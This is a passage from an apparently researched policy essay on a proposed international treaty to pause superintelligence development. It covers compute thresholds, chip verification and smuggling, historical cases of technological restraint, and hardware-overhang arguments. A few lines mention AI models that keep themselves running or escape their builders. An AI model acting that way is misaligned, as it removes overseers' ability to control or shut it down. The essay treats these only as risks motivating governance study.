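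The restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but aren't confident it would be enough.

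### What the treaty would cost, and who could block it

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks. The world would forgo beneficial AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might leak secrets, and governments could misuse the power to track researchers and monitor computers. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a good argument for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would be accepting foreign inspectors as protection against a threat that isn't imminent.

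The arrangement depends on the United States and China. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which would act by consensus, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing, so an American company might need a Chinese official's signature, and vice versa.

The council must agree by consensus to surprise inspections of suspected sites, so either superpower could block an inspection of its own territory. It could also stop the council from finding it in violation. The draft only partly solves this problem. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries may gather their own intelligence and take protective action without the council's approval. In practice, the treaty would restrain its two main members only as far as each was willing to watch and threaten the other.

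Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for any of this yet. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information, and building up to the full treaty.

### How governments could lose the option

If governments wait until they are frightened, the treaty may no longer be possible. Barnett, also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 ways this could happen and judges how easily governments could undo each one:

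| What fails | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | Chip monitoring proves unreliable |
| Training thresholds | Algorithmic progress continues; new kinds of AI need far less training compute | Training spreads across many sites; research restrictions fail | |
| Prevention of dangerous models | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases a model that can keep itself running | | |
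| Political support | | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts among states | AI companies block limits; states refuse inspections; nobody will punish violators |

Barnett thinks governments could reverse most of the political failures that make restraint look hopeless in 2026. A new leader could admit inspectors within weeks. But nobody can make people forget a published method or recall a file that thousands have copied. The claim that software spreads regardless of limits is strongest for these methods and files, yet it also gives any government that might someday want limits a reason to act before there is anything to spread.

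Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should be cautious. That reasoning has no obvious stopping point, since someone could have used it to demand drastic limits in 2020. It is more persuasive for precautions that impose little burden, such as Barnett's suggestions of tracking chips and encouraging small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying their own.

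### Why it matters to stop before training

A model that took 10,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the terabyte of parameters in one of the largest open-weight models. So a cluster small enough to escape the draft treaty's monitoring could run such a model.

This is deliberate, and it does little harm as long as the existing models aren't dangerous. If someone trained a dangerous one, governments would have to monitor small clusters as well as giant data centres. Deleting the model would not be enough, because developers make many copies during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

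Publishing a dangerous model's parameters would be worse still, because the developer couldn't withdraw copies that other people had downloaded. If the company kept the model on its own servers, it could shut it down by switching off the servers. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so unless developers stopped publishing, a government that waited for the first dangerous model might have little time before anyone could download a similar one.

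Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes any that could substantially help develop a more dangerous successor, or that somebody could modify to do so. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously fit this description, which is why their treaty lets everyone keep using existing AI. That judgement is now old, and companies have been racing to automate AI research. If a model released since then can do enough of that research, the treaty would have to restrict its use. Governments would then lose the most attractive part of the offer, that people could keep the AI they already have.

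### How quickly a threshold wears away

A compute threshold weakens even if everyone obeys it. *Algorithmic progress* means improvements in method that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If a dangerous model needs G times the permitted compute, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a model within the limit becomes dangerous after

t = ln G / ln r

years. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations and a dangerous model needs 10²⁶, so G is 100. At 3 times a year, the gap closes in 4.2 years. The same formula gives the time until a training job that now takes 10,000 chips needs only 16, if it runs for equally long:

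| Yearly fall in compute needed | A 100-fold gap closes in | 10,000 chips become 16 in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 9.3 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 5.9 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 2.8 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but not indefinitely. If training methods become 3 times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations within 4.2 years. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in a week, so the treaty would have to start monitoring much smaller clusters. Delay would also require a lower limit, because Scher and colleagues chose their numbers for the methods of mid-2025. If efficiency has improved tenfold a year, a training run at their limit in December 2026 would achieve what took about 20 times as much compute 16 months earlier.

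This is also why they want to restrict research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, a developer free of limits could close a 100-fold gap in 1.7 years. A cap on compute alone would add two and a half years, bringing the total to 4.2. If algorithmic efficiency instead grows sixtyfold a year, the cap would add less than four months.

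### Is it 3 times a year or 60?

Both numbers appear in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The lower one comes from earlier research by Anson Ho and colleagues on language models from 2012 to 2023, which covered only the first and usually largest stage of training. The higher one is Scher's calculation for 2023 to 2025, which includes the later stages. For each of many performance levels, Scher found the models that had reached it with record-low compute and measured how fast the record fell. Weighting the results by judgement gave about 60 times a year. The median result was 16 times a year.

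Other estimates mostly fall in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6 times a year, but its methods produce estimates from 1 to 50. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now guesses about 10, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50, and says his guess could easily change. The data are poor because companies often don't disclose their training compute, and models can improve on a benchmark without improving as much at real work.

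The figure of 60 is probably too high for the purpose of a treaty. It measures *catch-up* progress, or the drop in the compute developers need to reach a level someone else has already reached. Part of that drop comes from training a small model on a large one's answers. In one early case described by Epoch AI, this preserved 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The first developer to build a dangerous model couldn't use this shortcut, because there would be no earlier one to copy.

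A cap might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The most important was the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. At around 10¹⁵ operations, all the improvements tested together cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 8, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for a decade of progress at the frontier. If future improvements follow the same pattern, developers who can't do huge runs will gain less from them. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, so the conclusion about frontier models depends on extending the trend across five powers of ten. And a limit of 10²⁴ would still let developers keep most of the benefit of existing improvements.

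It seems most reasonable to assume that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3 to 10 each year. A compute cap on its own would then give roughly two to four years before a 100-fold gap closed. That is useful, but much less than the decades Scher and colleagues have in mind. A single discovery could also shorten that time without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the slower rate.

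*Distributed training*, which divides a training run among distant sites, would weaken the limits in another way. Developers normally keep the chips for a large run close together because the chips have to exchange data very quickly. AI companies and smaller groups are publishing research on how to spread them out. If they succeed, inspectors will learn less from the size of any one cluster. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters or relying more on their intelligence agencies, but either would make the regime more intrusive.

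### What inspectors could check now

Inspectors have two jobs. They must check that the chips a country has declared are doing what it says, and that it has no large collection of chips it hasn't declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts and identified six kinds of evidence that could help with both:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
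- devices that examine the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- reports from whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Only the last three are more or less ready, since they need people more than new technology. The technical methods still have serious weaknesses, and engineers have yet to build or properly test many of them. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but these solutions are still far from being devices that two hostile governments would both trust.

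Using several methods helps a lot if they fail independently. Three methods that each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation would together expose it 87.5% of the time, and six would expose it 98% of the time. The three methods that are ready are not fully independent, because they all work badly against a small and loyal group. Whether they are good enough depends on how much each side has to trust the other. The required level of trust ranged from 11% to 73% in the models of a race between states.

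Progress on the hardware has been slow. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could reliably report their own use, even under a government that wanted to cheat. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress and thought the estimate still applied. Barnett wrote in 2026 that the mechanisms had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

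Inspectors can already do a crude check by confirming that a data centre's chips have no power. This would make a halt at known sites fairly easy to verify, but it would also prevent people from using those chips for anything else. Better technology would help more with letting people keep using AI during a halt than with finding undeclared chips.

Barnett points out that rival states would need largely the same monitoring to slow AI development as to stop it. Anyone who thinks these states could never verify a ban should therefore also doubt that they could verify an agreed pace. A government that limits only its own companies has a much easier task, since it can send in inspectors without another country's consent.

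### Chips that went missing

The United States has been trying to keep advanced AI chips out of China since October 2022. In May 2025 Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that any were being diverted and pointed out that one of its systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". In *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, Caro (2026) contrasts the two statements and argues that Nvidia grew rich by selling to everyone without having to know where its chips ended up.

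Huang's admission followed months of bad news. In October, Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, covered reports that American officials had found gaps in Nvidia's checks. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reported on buyers the controls should have stopped. By December the Justice Department had brought at least five prosecutions over alleged smuggling, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

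A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad instead of importing them. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the American controls, issued a rule meant to stop remote access from becoming a way around restrictions on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China. That amount is equivalent to about 760 H100s, nearly 50 times the size of cluster that the draft treaty would monitor. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It formally abolished most of a 2025 rule that would have set up worldwide licensing, which would have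 been closer to what a global limit needs.

This supports the sceptics up to a point. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) notes that nobody has established how many chips have reached China. Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because they leave few reliable records. A treaty would also have to meet a higher standard than export controls. If the controls stopped 99% of a million chips, they would slow Chinese companies greatly, but the other 10,000 might be enough for one frontier training run, and one run can be enough to make a treaty against superintelligence fail.

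But the comparison is also unfair to a treaty, because the American government is trying to keep chips from a country whose government wants them. Under an agreement, the Chinese government would help look for them, at least if it meant to comply. People would hardly risk prison to smuggle two-tonne computers if Chinese companies could easily do without them, so the smuggling is evidence that software and know-how are not enough on their own.

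Barnett recommends that the next generation of chips be built to report their location and to stop working if they don't. This would not affect chips already in use, and each year that chips are sold without this feature adds to the number that governments would later have to find.

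## Have societies ever held back a technology they wanted?

Inspectors can help only as long as governments want a limit. Many people conclude from history that lasting restraint is impossible, because someone always builds a useful technology eventually. If they are right, a limit on AI could affect when superintelligence arrives and who builds it, but not whether it arrives.

### The case for inevitability

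*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) carefully states this idea as the *technological completion conjecture*. According to the conjecture, if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Even if nobody funds a particular line of research, general progress may eventually make it so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

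Bostrom allows that the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too hard to develop however long people tried, or people might never develop one that they could have, even while other research continued. A permanent ban on superintelligence would require the second outcome. But the conjecture doesn't specify when a technology will be developed, so a ban could last 500 years even if the conjecture is true. Bostrom adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

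Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go much further in *The future of AI is already written*. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses now. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for work there. (Matthew Barnett of Mechanize is not the Barnett who listed the ways governments could lose the option of a halt.) The conclusion is convenient for a firm whose critics want it to stop, though their commercial interest doesn't make them wrong.

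Their main evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman each found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for two inventors filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs had irrigation, street grids and tax officials much as the Spanish did, despite more than 10,000 years of separation from Europe.

This is good evidence that inventions rarely depend on one inventor, so a single laboratory is unlikely to prevent much by giving up. It is weak evidence about bans, because nobody was trying to stop people from smelting aluminium. The Aztecs are also an awkward example, since Mesoamericans put wheels on small clay figures but never built carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. The economist Matt Clancy sees some truth in both views. He thinks people explore a vast range of possible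 technologies haphazardly, but the useful part of that range may be small enough that they reach the same technologies by different routes.

Barnett and his co-founders discuss the United States' attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years as the software spread online. They don't count nuclear power as a success for restraint, because countries could burn coal or gas instead. They accept human cloning as an apparent counterexample, but point out that it would take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage. They end up defending a narrower claim, that prevention fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and they concede that delay may be possible. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that humanity could become better at coordinating. That is possible, but the record so far is the best available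 guide to how hard it is.

### Biologists who stopped themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making *recombinant DNA*. Some worried that they might accidentally make a harmless gut bacterium dangerous. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on some of these experiments. *Trust in Science*, an article comparing this episode with later gene editing, explains that the request covered only two types. One would put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into DNA that copies itself in bacteria, and the other would add DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses.

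Many scientists protested the pause in recombinant DNA research, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Seven months later, 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and agreed to resume the research under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. Some experiments required airlocks and protective clothing, and some required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the institutes paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money.

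The scientists gave up very little. Francis Black of Yale had complained at an earlier meeting that safety precautions would use up grant money and delay progress against cancer, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts. But the delay was brief, and regulators loosened the rules once the dangers proved small. Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that researchers had since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without incident.

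Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a short pause on specified work, but not for a ban. Berg doubted that the same approach would work for newer controversies, such as embryo research. In 1974 the scientists doing the work raised the alarm themselves, and they settled the matter before anyone had taken a fixed position. Later disputes involved more money and deeper moral conflicts. AI researchers have also raised the alarm about their own work, but their industry now has trillions of dollars at stake.

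Biologists tried something similar in December 2024, when 38 scientists published an appeal in the journal Science against building *mirror life*. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use only one of them. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the reversed forms. Immune systems might not recognize it and predators might not be able to digest it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Some of the scientists had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, but the group argued that nobody should do so without strong evidence that it would be safe.

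They gave up a research goal that was probably at least a decade away, and left chemists free to make mirror molecules for medicines. That makes the appeal easy to follow, and nobody has yet been able to break it. But it shows that experts can turn against a technology before it exists, which is what opponents of superintelligence are asking AI researchers to do.

### Cloned and edited babies

Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and many governments soon banned human cloning. The US Congress never passed a national ban, but nobody has credibly shown that they produced a cloned baby in the 30 years since Dolly. Giving up human cloning has been a small sacrifice, since few people want a clone and there are other ways to have children.

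Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants can inherit, is a harder test of restraint because it could prevent disease. In 2020, the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* found that 75 of 106 countries prohibited it, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it.

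In 2018 one scientist, He Jiankui, went ahead anyway, announcing in Hong Kong that twins had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2021 China amended its criminal law to cover the cloning of embryos and unethical gene editing, according to *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China*. But the scientific objection was partly about timing. The organizers of the Hong Kong summit called the risks too great for trials but thought it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards them, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*.

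American restraint on embryo editing depends on a provision of about 100 words that Congress has attached to its spending bills every year for roughly a decade. The provision stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that several start-ups now want to develop the technology, and that one has considered experimenting in the United Arab Emirates. Stein's NPR report *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) says that by September a New York company, Origin Genomics, was publicly arguing that the benefits could outweigh the risks.

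This ban, too, has meant giving up little medical benefit. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who are almost certain to pass on one of 19 genetic disorders without editing. Most other couples at risk can screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. Far more parents might want cleverer or taller children, but experts doubt that editing could do much for traits that depend on many genes. If it becomes able to, the ban will face much more pressure.

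### Germ weapons and atomic bombs

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975 and forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, report that it has 188 member states and that there is no documented case in 50 years of one country attacking another with a biological agent. But the treaty has no verification system.

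The Soviet Union took advantage of that. It had helped sponsor the treaty, but after signing in 1972 it secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to the British, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

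The ban on using biological weapons has held much better than the ban on making them. Germs are hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own side, and the superpowers could deter each other with nuclear weapons. This record is a poor precedent for a treaty against superintelligence, because a system built in secret could escape from its builders even if they never meant to use it against anyone.

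Nuclear weapons offered the kind of overwhelming advantage that Barnett and his co-founders have in mind. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but by 2026 only nine did. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas writes that countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

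The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Most countries promised not to acquire them, in return for civilian technology and a promise by the existing nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. American protection also gave allies such as Japan and West Germany a substitute for bombs of their own. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it and built a bomb. Holding back can also harm a country, and many Ukrainians regret that theirs gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in the 1990s.

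The record on testing is similar. A treaty in 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so the superpowers tested underground instead. A ban on all nuclear tests followed in 1996 but never came into force. Even so, in the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, only North Korea is known to have tested any. Seismometers can pick up underground explosions from far away, which makes cheating difficult.

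These treaties came too late to prevent nuclear weapons, but they kept the weapons from spreading widely. That mattered a great deal, because each additional nuclear power makes a war somewhat more likely. But if the first superintelligence could kill everyone, a treaty that let nine countries build one would be useless.

### What people have given up

In many of these cases people gave up something they didn't want very much. AI Impacts has looked for harder ones in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. To qualify, someone must have expected to gain substantially from a technology and turned it down because of harms that would fall on others or for ethical reasons. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated:

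| What people held back | What held it back | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | Political decisions and public opposition | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |
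| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines | Ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during the covid pandemic |

The losses are rough estimates, but they are large enough to cast doubt on the idea that financial incentives always prevail. Geoengineering might cost only $1 billion to $10 billion a year, about a thousandth of its estimated benefit. The cases cited as proof that societies can hold back also show that restraint can be a mistake, because people died as a result.

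In the cases on this list, society would have gained far more from the technology than the people who had to decide whether to pursue it. A drug company, for example, could not have collected most of the value of ending the pandemic a month earlier. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much more of the value of their products.

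The geoengineering case also shows that a norm can weaken suddenly. For decades climate scientists treated geoengineering as taboo. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives a longer list, including fracking, genetically modified food and new recreational drugs. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, suspects economic forces are weaker than people think, because small obstacles can also hold back valuable technologies. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

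Grace also argues that if an AI would probably destroy the world, its makers have no more economic reason to build it than to build a machine that hurts its own user, although they might still build it by mistake. This is a good answer to the claim that incentives make superintelligence inevitable, but it works only if the people in charge believe in the danger. A company head who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% may still be very tempted to build the AI.

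### How AI compares

The successes tend to share a few features, and AI has only some of them:

| Feature that helps restraint | Example | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Few plants can make the material for nuclear bombs | Yes for training, which needs chips from very few companies; no for running published models |
| Visible activity | Seismometers detect nuclear tests | Partly: big data centres are conspicuous, but what their chips are doing is not |
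| Good substitutes | Couples can screen embryos instead of editing them | Partly: existing models and specialized tools can do some of the same work |
| Weak military value | Cloning wins no wars | No |
| No profit along the way | Nobody sells half-finished mirror bacteria | No: companies earn money from each stronger model |
| One violation does little harm | He Jiankui's experiment affected few people | No, if a single system could endanger everyone |

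Countries can forgo a technology despite its military value, as most have done with nuclear weapons. But those countries were forgoing a weapon that others already had, usually under pressure from a superpower. No superpower has ever agreed to forgo a weapon it considered decisive before anyone had built it.

Profits made during development may be a bigger obstacle. Maas notes that countries found it easier to abandon projects that would take a long time, had uncertain rewards and produced nothing worth selling along the way. It also helped when one institution controlled the work. AI has several rival developers, and every step towards superintelligence has so far produced something customers would pay for. Opponents of restraint can fairly say that no past case of successful restraint combined so much commercial and military interest with so little room for violations.

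However, a technology's features can change. Governments could make AI activity more visible by requiring chips to report their location. A serious accident could also turn the public against AI, as Chernobyl and Fukushima did with nuclear power. AI Impacts warns that such reactions are hard to predict or steer. After Chernobyl, much of the public concluded that nuclear power should be abandoned, though the accident was at least as good a reason to build better reactors.

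### The cases that go uncounted

Any list like this is incomplete and makes restraint look rarer than it is, because people remember the weapons that countries built better than the ones they never built. Maas mentions Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and the "death dust" radiological weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. He has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and suspects that there are many more without public records.

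But people also abandon technologies because they don't work or cost too much. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars after 1900 partly to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous, but also expensive and largely pointless once missiles could do the same job. Maas says that many of his 160 cases need much more study, so they are best treated as leads.

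Secret violations create the opposite bias by making restraint look more successful than it was. Until 1989, a historian could easily have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as an almost complete success. Other treaties may also have undetected violators that we count as complying. Violations are easiest to hide in small-scale work such as growing germs and hardest to hide when they involve nuclear explosions, with training a frontier model somewhere in between.

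### For ever, or for a time

Barnett and his co-founders expect delays, so most of these cases would not surprise them. The recombinant DNA pause lasted seven months, the American rule on edited embryos has lasted about ten years, and the ban on biological weapons has lasted more than 50 years, with a large violation. These cases show that people can sometimes restrain a useful technology, but they can't refute the claim that restraint always ends, because the limits still in place could fail later.

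Grace thinks people conclude too easily that a delay is worthless because it can't last for ever. Suppose a limit has a 3% chance of collapsing each year. It has only about a 5% chance of lasting a century, so its eventual failure is nearly inevitable, but it has a 54% chance of lasting 20 years. Bostrom's formula for when to launch superintelligence mostly gave delays shorter than 20 years.

The yearly chance that a limit on AI would fail is probably well above 3%, given how AI compares with the earlier cases. At 15% a year, a limit would have a 44% chance of lasting five years and a 4% chance of lasting 20. That is much too fragile for a treaty that needs decades, but it could still be useful if researchers knew how to use five years. The biologists of 1974 had an unusually manageable task, because they only needed to agree on airlocks, weakened bacteria and a few other precautions. They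 had written the rules within two years.

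## Could limiting AI make the danger worse?

A limit on AI might leave humanity in more danger than no limit, even if governments enforced it for years. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would deprive safety researchers of models to study, cause a sudden leap in capabilities when it ended, and drive research to careless laboratories and countries. Critics also commonly object that enforcing a limit could give someone far too much power.

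### A jump when the pause ends

Factories can keep making chips during a ban on training stronger models. The computing power that accumulates unused during a pause is called a *hardware overhang*. Suppose the compute available for the largest training run doubles every six months, and governments ban larger runs for two years. When the ban ends, developers will have 16 times as much compute as they last used. They could immediately train a model with all of it, without researchers ever studying the intermediate models that would have used 2, 4 and 8 times as much.

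The pause would not make the new model arrive any earlier. The worry is that sudden progress is more dangerous than gradual progress, because people have less time to find one model's faults before a much stronger one appears.

The size of the jump depends on what continues during the two years:

| What continues during the pause | Jump in usable compute |
|---|---|
| Computing becomes cheaper, halving in price every 2.5 years, but budgets stay the same | 1.7 times |
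| Available compute doubles once a year | 4 times |
| Available compute doubles every six months, as before | 16 times |
| The same, and training methods become 3 times as efficient each year | Equivalent to 144 times |

Belrose used a doubling time of 2.5 years, which describes graphics chips between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a 16-fold overhang takes ten years to build up. Compute can double every six months only if companies also buy many more chips, and they would have less reason to do so if they couldn't use them to train better models. They would still need a lot of chips to run existing models for customers, so the actual doubling time is probably somewhere in the middle of the table's range.

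For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a case where something external had paused a technology, its main input had kept improving, and progress had then quickly returned to the old trend. The closest he found was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted attempts on it in 1939, and it made no significant progress until 1963, when drivers began using jet engines developed for aircraft. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, though it didn't quite return to the earlier trend.

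Heninger concluded that after a pause, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than jump. His evidence is weaker than the number of graphs suggests, because a graph counts against overhang (a jump after a pause) only if something external had paused progress, and he doesn't count how many graphs meet that condition. A reader of AI Impacts also objected that AI may be unusual because compute could be its main bottleneck.

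Heninger suggests that investors and talented people leave a field after a ban, and that makers of its inputs lose an important customer. Both seem likely for AI. He also thinks governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with strict rules. That would prevent a jump, but it won't reassure anyone who supports a pause only because it is supposed to end.

Governments could instead prevent an overhang by limiting chips as well as training, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would. Barten and Meindertsma, two campaigners for a pause, proposed in 2023 that new consumer hardware should be unable to do large-scale training and that governments should closely monitor any hardware that could.

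The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the group behind *AI 2027*, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if their deal collapsed, each country would destroy the computing power the other had built since signing. To make this possible, they could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or build new data centres in third countries, where attacking them would be less likely to start a world war. This would remove the overhang of computing power built up during the delay, but each superpower would have to give its main rival the means to destroy its newest computers.

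A less drastic solution is to control how developers use the extra chips. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory whose compute quadruples in a year. If the laboratory spent half of its compute on capability research before a one-year pause, it can resume at its original pace using one eighth of its compute and spend the rest on safety and customers. The overhang causes a jump in capabilities only if nothing limits the pace of research after the pause.

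In Gan's model, a one-year pause can slightly reduce the risk even if researchers learn nothing during it. The laboratory resumes with more compute, so it spends less time with each of the dangerous models that follow. But this assumes that a given advance is no more dangerous when it happens quickly, and people who fear an overhang dispute that assumption.

Growing compute can also undermine an agreement before the pause ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival six months behind a leader that has halted. If the rival started cheating at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. If it started after a year, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more chips. The leader would have less time to respond, so it would need to pay for more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth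 that expense after 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The payoffs are invented, so these timings are only illustrative, but the shrinking catch-up time is a reason a pause might need stricter inspections as it goes on.

### When careless developers take the lead

A limit that only careful developers obey gives careless ones time to overtake them. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander (2023) argued that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so weak enforcement would hurt them the most. Belrose expected the least safety-conscious researchers to take jobs at laboratories in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely. The same argument is still commonly made about countries, as in Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

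How soon a careless developer takes over depends on the size of the lead and on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. A follower that learns mostly from the leader's methods and models slows down when the leader stops, because it has less and less left to copy. Gan calculates the time it needs to catch up as

T = L × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

where L is the leader's lead in months, and u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. This assumes that its own research continues at a steady pace. For a lead of six months, the formula gives:

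| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| 50% | 8 months |
| 80% | 12 months |
| 90% | 15 months |

A six-month lead could give a country about a year to pause alone without falling behind. It could slow down for longer, because in Gan's main scenario the follower's own research moves at only 13% of the leader's full speed. The leader would stay ahead at any pace above that, though its lead would shrink. *America First*, an essay from August 2026, similarly suggests that slowing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere, though it calls this speculation.

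However, nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on copying. Gan derives the share, 81%, from the AI Futures Project's guess that catching up would take about a year. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. In that case, a long American pause would very likely let China take the lead, but a pause of two or three months might not.

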